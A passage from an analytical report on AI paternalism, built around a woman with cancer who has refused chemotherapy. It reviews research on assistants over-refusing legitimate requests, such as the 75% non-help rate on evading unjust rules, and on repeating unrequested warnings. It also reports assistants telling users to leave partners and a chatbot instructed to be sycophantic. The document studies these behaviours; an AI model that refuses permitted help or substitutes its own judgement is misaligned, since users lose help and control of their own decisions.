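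The result is limited because the participants were all students at one university and 32 of the original 134 dropped out early. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) lists a 2019 attempt to repeat an earlier study of habituation to security warnings. The attempt added a payment and apparently could not reproduce the original data.

The students overlooked warnings that contained something new and important because those warnings looked like the harmless ones. This is a more serious problem for the company than a warning that does no good. Suppose the woman has read forty paragraphs urging her to see an oncologist and then tells the assistant that she fainted twice during her fast. If the advice to get medical help appears in the same place and in much the same words, she may skip it. *The Fog of Warnings* reports, from three further experiments, that habituation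 to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings, and that making the warnings look different reduces the effect. Leaving out the routine reminders could therefore make her more likely to notice the urgent one, as well as sparing her the annoyance.

A company might instead vary its reminders, as Vance and colleagues did, so that she keeps noticing them. But she has asked not to see them, and a reminder designed to hold her attention intrudes on her more than one she can skim past. The company can't easily argue that the reminders are harmless because she can ignore them, since their usefulness depends on her noticing them.

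Warnings in chatbots may also fail when people do notice them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a 2026 experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner above the conversation, and one version cautioned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not make it less influential. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users take a disclaimer about errors as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the answer more.

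The woman's reminders are about her treatment rather than the chatbot's reliability, so they might work differently from these labels. A warning about reliability would also be more useful to her before she followed a fasting plan than when she asked for a soup recipe. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health chatbots, some participants read cards about the chatbot's risks before using it and marked whether they had already known each one. A company could let the woman mark the advice about the oncologist in the same way. The assistant would then have a record that she knew it and could save its warnings for things she had not yet heard.

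## What deployed AI assistants do and what their users report

Whether a user gets a refusal or a repeated warning depends on the rules a company writes for its assistant and how closely the model follows them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules. Under them, the woman with cancer has a fairly good case for her survival figures and a weaker one for the fasting plan. But one large test of many companies' models suggests that users often get no help even when they have a good reason for their request. Users mostly dislike refusals, though at least one later thought a refusal had been right. Others have regretted letting an assistant make a personal decision for them.

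### OpenAI's written rules

The rules are in OpenAI's public Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. The document changes, and OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that it would not write a blog post about every update. A user nine days into a fast that the assistant planned might therefore not learn of a change until the assistant stops helping.

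The Model Spec ranks the instructions a model receives, with OpenAI's first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In the February post, OpenAI said that most of the rules are guidelines that developers and users can override.

Under this ranking, the assistant should normally honor the woman's request to stop advising her to see an oncologist, unless one of OpenAI's firmer rules or an instruction from the developer conflicts with it. If a hospital provides the assistant and instructs it to recommend an oncologist in every answer, the hospital's instruction outranks her request. The same model might therefore honor her request in ChatGPT but not in the hospital's assistant.

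OpenAI also wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and should avoid steering them with an agenda. The company could defend mentioning the oncologist once as information she needs to decide, but it could hardly defend the reminder under her soup recipe.

The October 27, 2025 version covers two ways an assistant can cause harm that bear on her other requests. One is by making mistakes. The remedies OpenAI (2025) lists include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own informed decisions. These remedies support giving her survival figures and saying how uncertain they are, rather than withholding them because they might be wrong.

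The other way an assistant can cause harm is by following harmful instructions. OpenAI gives two examples, providing instructions for self-harm and helping a user carry out a violent act, and admits that such cases involve "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm." It wants the model to obey unless a request falls into certain categories.

These examples group harm to the user with harm to other people. Davis and Mathison would separate them, because they think a competent person should be the judge of her own good. OpenAI may still have a good reason to be strict about self-harm instructions, since many people who ask for them are probably in crisis and may lack capacity. That reason is weaker for the fasting plan, because many people fast for ordinary reasons and the woman has explained her diagnosis and her decision. But a long water-only fast could badly hurt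 someone with cancer, so it isn't obvious whether her request should be treated as strictly.

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that requests in the excepted categories required "refusal or extra caution", but by October it had changed the exception's wording to "refusal or safe completion". *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) describes safe completion as withholding harmful assistance while remaining helpful where appropriate. The assistant might decline to write a day-by-day plan for the woman but tell her what makes long fasts dangerous and which symptoms need a doctor. That would serve her better than a flat refusal. However, the new wording doesn't show that the models changed.

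In its 2026 post, OpenAI also gave a reason for not letting models choose which instructions to follow. If it trained them to obey only what it considered good for society, it wrote, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The same worry applies to judging what is good for one person. A company that ranks its own view of fasting above the woman's makes that judgement for a very large number of users whose lives it knows little about. Naming categories of request lets outsiders read and object to them, though somebody at the company still has to judge what belongs in each one.

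### Declining one thing and refusing to talk

Suppose the woman tells the assistant that she is frightened and has thought about ending her life. The assistant should not help her do it, but it can keep talking to her. Goel and colleagues distinguish refusing harmful help from refusing to engage with a person who needs support. They gave eight language models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and used another AI model to assess the replies.

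Only a few models often refused to engage. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused to engage with 21 to 28% of posts, depending on their source. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10 to 19% and GPT-4o-mini 3 to 7%, while most of the others hardly ever refused. Poor replies were much more widespread. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, between 18 and 64% of each model's replies had at least one fault, such as overlooking what the person had disclosed or giving inaccurate information.

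Llama-3.1-8B's replies did not become safer when it refused less. When Goel and colleagues added labels naming the suicidal themes in each Reddit post, the model's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also gave significantly more faulty replies to the labeled posts, and no model gave significantly fewer.

Guidance from clinicians worked much better. It told the models to acknowledge the person's distress, check on her immediate safety and help her find support. With it, the share of faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less.

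The posts were not conversations with a chatbot, and an AI model's assessment can't show whether a reply would have helped anyone. People in a suicidal crisis may also lack capacity, whereas the woman is competent to decide about chemotherapy. Still, the results weaken the idea that a company must choose between refusing to engage and giving a dangerous answer. An assistant that won't write the fasting plan can still answer the rest of the woman's message.

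### Whether refusals follow the reasons for them

Davis and Mathison accept some reasons for declining a request and reject others, so it matters whether a model's refusals depend on reasons at all. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this with 1,290 AI-written requests for help in breaking rules. In some, the rule was fair and a good assistant should decline. In the rest, the rule did not deserve obedience because its makers had no proper authority, it was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling case for an exception. For example, a user might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that her employer had changed retroactively.

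The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The models gave no usable help in 75.4% of their replies about bad rules (14,650 of 19,430).

"Blind" slightly overstates this. The models helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules, so they were nearly six times as likely to help when the rule was bad. The 75.4% also includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or a lawful alternative. A tenant might be glad to learn how to complain about a discriminatory policy, even though she asked how to get around it.

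Dangerous knowledge explains only some of the refusals. An automated check found that 57.4% of the cases with bad rules required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to break into computer systems. In the remaining cases, the models still failed to help 59.6% of the time.

The models often discussed the user's reason but still declined to help. According to the AI model that Pattison and colleagues used as a judge, 56.5% of the unhelpful replies about bad rules discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Two human reviewers found such discussion less often than the judge did, so the true share is probably lower. If models treat health choices the same way, the woman could explain that she has heard the case for chemotherapy and accepts the risks of a fast, and get a reply that acknowledges all of this but gives her none of the help she asked for.

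The study did not cover health choices, though, and a model may discuss one reason and decline for another. The judge found that about 70% of the unhelpful replies mentioned a separate harm, such as physical danger or legal trouble, but it exaggerated this too. Declining because of a danger only to the user would count as AI caution, but the study did not separate replies that mentioned such a danger from those that mentioned danger to other people.

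A model that helps more often doesn't necessarily judge better. Grok 4 helped with the highest share of the requests about bad rules, 58.0%, and a version of GPT-5.4-mini helped with the lowest, 7.7%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules. A model that would write the fasting plan for anybody, including someone in a mental health crisis, has not recognised the woman's competence.

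### How users vote

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He used a trained classifier to sort the answers by whether the model had refused or added a disclaimer, and whether its reason was "ethical" (legal, moral or safety concerns) or "technical" (problems such as having no access to live data).

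| Type of answer | Wins in all comparisons | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won only 36% of the time because many comparisons ended in a tie. Ethical refusals did much worse than technical ones, even against the same kind of competing response. We would expect this if paternalism is an insult, as Shiffrin argues, because only an ethical refusal seems to pass judgement on the user. Pasch suggests that users may find ethical refusals patronising, but the votes don't record the voters' reasons.

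The figures don't isolate how users feel about AI caution. Some of the ethical refusals protected other people, such as refusals to explain how to hack a computer. The requests also differed between the groups. Users may already suspect that a chatbot can't supply the current gold price, but they expect it to tell a joke when asked.

Users penalize ethical disclaimers far less than ethical refusals. In one example of a disclaimer, a user asked for a betting formula to recover losses, and the model said that it did not encourage gambling but supplied formulas anyway. After controlling for the models involved, the length of the answers and other factors, an ethical disclaimer lowered a model's chance of winning the vote by about 7 percentage points, and an ethical refusal lowered it by about 37. The woman would probably react similarly if the assistant gave her the survival figures with one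 sentence of advice. But each vote concerned a single answer, so the data don't show how she would feel after reading the same sentence many times.

Users were slightly more accepting of refusals when a request was plainly risky. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, flagged 30% of the requests that assistants had refused on ethical grounds. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of their comparisons, compared with 7% for the rest. Longer ethical refusals also did better than short ones, which broadly agrees with the controlled experiments on how assistants phrase a refusal.

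Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose to compare chatbots, so they may not resemble people who need an answer about their health. Pasch also excluded every conversation longer than a single request and reply, so the data don't show whether a model that refused would have helped after the user explained herself.

### Feeling misjudged

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Of the 32 users, 13 had experienced a refusal.

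Several users felt that the assistant had misjudged them. One man was chatting about how alcohol made him more tired as he got older when the assistant replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He said he obviously knew he could see a doctor, and called the reply "infantilizing". Another user was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the assistant said it could not break curses. A disabled woman said that suggestions to take a walk outside were ableist.

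Each of these people complained about something other than missing information. The man, who had not asked for medical advice, was offended that the assistant replied as if he had never thought of going to a doctor. The woman's complaint about the paragraph under her soup recipe was similar.

The disabled woman also preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject, because a blunt one let her know she was being refused. This is only one person's preference, but it supports the view that an assistant should decline openly. Other users and the professionals wanted people to be told about the assistant's limits before they came to rely on it. One therapist compared this with telling her patients at the start when she would have to break confidentiality.

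The professionals agreed with the users that assistants were too quick to decline. One considered an assistant's refusal to tell someone where to find methamphetamine. She understood the refusal but said she would have asked what the person wanted from the drug. She imagined a tenant whose landlord had offered to forgive the rent in exchange for it. Asking might reveal that the tenant's real problem was money. A few questions could also help with the fasting plan.

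However, the professionals mostly supported the assistants' referrals. One said it was best to defer to human professionals because nobody could know how a user would interpret a chatbot's reply. A user who had been angry at a refusal later thought that ChatGPT "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance." He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The suggestion of a crisis line was much less useful to the disabled woman, because she feared that calling it could bring the police to her door.

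The same advice can therefore help one person and be useless to another. Advice to see an oncologist helps the woman more if she can get an appointment than if she lives four hours from a cancer clinic. If an assistant knew her circumstances, a single piece of advice that took them into account could help her more than generic advice repeated forty times.

In the survey, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the effects of particular refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both near the middle. Participants rated the effects over days or months as better than those in the first few hours (4.07 against 3.49). A user's anger at the time may therefore exaggerate the harm, but participants were giving opinions about cases, and the researchers did not follow anyone for months.

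The sample probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. The cases came mainly from news stories and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe a bad experience than a good one. The participants all lived in the United States, and because they had volunteered, they may have had unusually strong views. The interviews show how a refusal can insult someone, but not how often this happens.

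### Users who hand over their decisions

Some users behave as if they don't want to make their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They used Anthropic's models to look for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

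Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common in conversations about personal matters, appearing in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness.

In many of these conversations, users asked the assistant "what should I do" or "what do I say", and it wrote complete messages for them to send to partners and relatives, sometimes over hundreds of exchanges. Others asked it to judge someone they loved. The assistant called partners "toxic" or told users to leave them, and users rarely objected.

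Some users regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,500. The real figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message don't usually tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, however, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of approving ratings than average. This is another reason not to rely on user satisfaction. The votes in Chatbot Arena show that people want answers, but some of the answers they want may leave them less in charge of their own lives.

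The study also gives companies a reason to hold back for the sake of users' independence, apart from any concern for their health or safety. If a woman asks whether to leave her husband, the assistant could help her work out what she wants from the marriage instead of telling her she deserves better, which leaves the decision with her. But if she had already decided to leave and asked for help with the letter, it would be paternalistic for the company to decline because she would grow by writing it herself, even though the aim would be her independence.

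Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgements for hers, even if it is well-intentioned. The warning applies equally to an assistant that tells people whom to divorce and one that keeps pressing a woman to reconsider chemotherapy. They do not regard deferring to someone as a problem in itself, since adults sometimes choose to do it.

The woman with cancer has made her own decision and wants to know what it is likely to mean for her. Withholding the survival figures could leave her with a less accurate picture of her situation, and the researchers count inaccurate beliefs as disempowering. Their findings would be a better argument for caution if she had asked the assistant whether to have chemotherapy and treated the reply as an order.

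The data come from one company's users over a single week. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for a script had spent the previous month thinking about what to say. Their classifier came within one level of severity of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is reassuring about the broad pattern, but the counts of very rare events could still be wrong.

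### Messages required by law

State law requires some warnings. According to Tang and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines and to report on how they use their protocols. Companion chatbots are products that people talk to for company, so the law may not cover a general-purpose assistant.

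Suppose the law did cover the woman's assistant, and she mentioned suicidal thoughts after asking it not to recommend professional help. The company would still have to refer her to a hotline. It might have no opinion about her judgement, so if she found the referral insulting, her complaint would be with the legislature. But the legislature has a better reason to require this referral than a company has to remind her about the oncologist a fifth time, because her suicidal thoughts are new information and raise a real doubt about her capacity.

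As in *Stuart*, she could not avoid the message by switching providers. But a line of text with a telephone number imposes far less on her than a compulsory description of an ultrasound image would.

Tang and colleagues worry that such laws may encourage companies to adopt standard replies that are easy to defend in court, with little attention to the person. They raise this as a research question and have not measured it. One therapist they interviewed warned that a user who gets only a crisis number may feel that the AI is "hanging up on them".

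Their description of the law includes no requirement that a company end the conversation after the referral. The clinicians' guidance that Goel and colleagues tested also called for directing people in crisis to crisis services, but it had the models respond to the person's distress too. The same therapist suggested naming two services, a telephone line and a text line, and asking the user which she would be more likely to use. The woman would still receive a referral she had not asked for, but she could choose how to use it.
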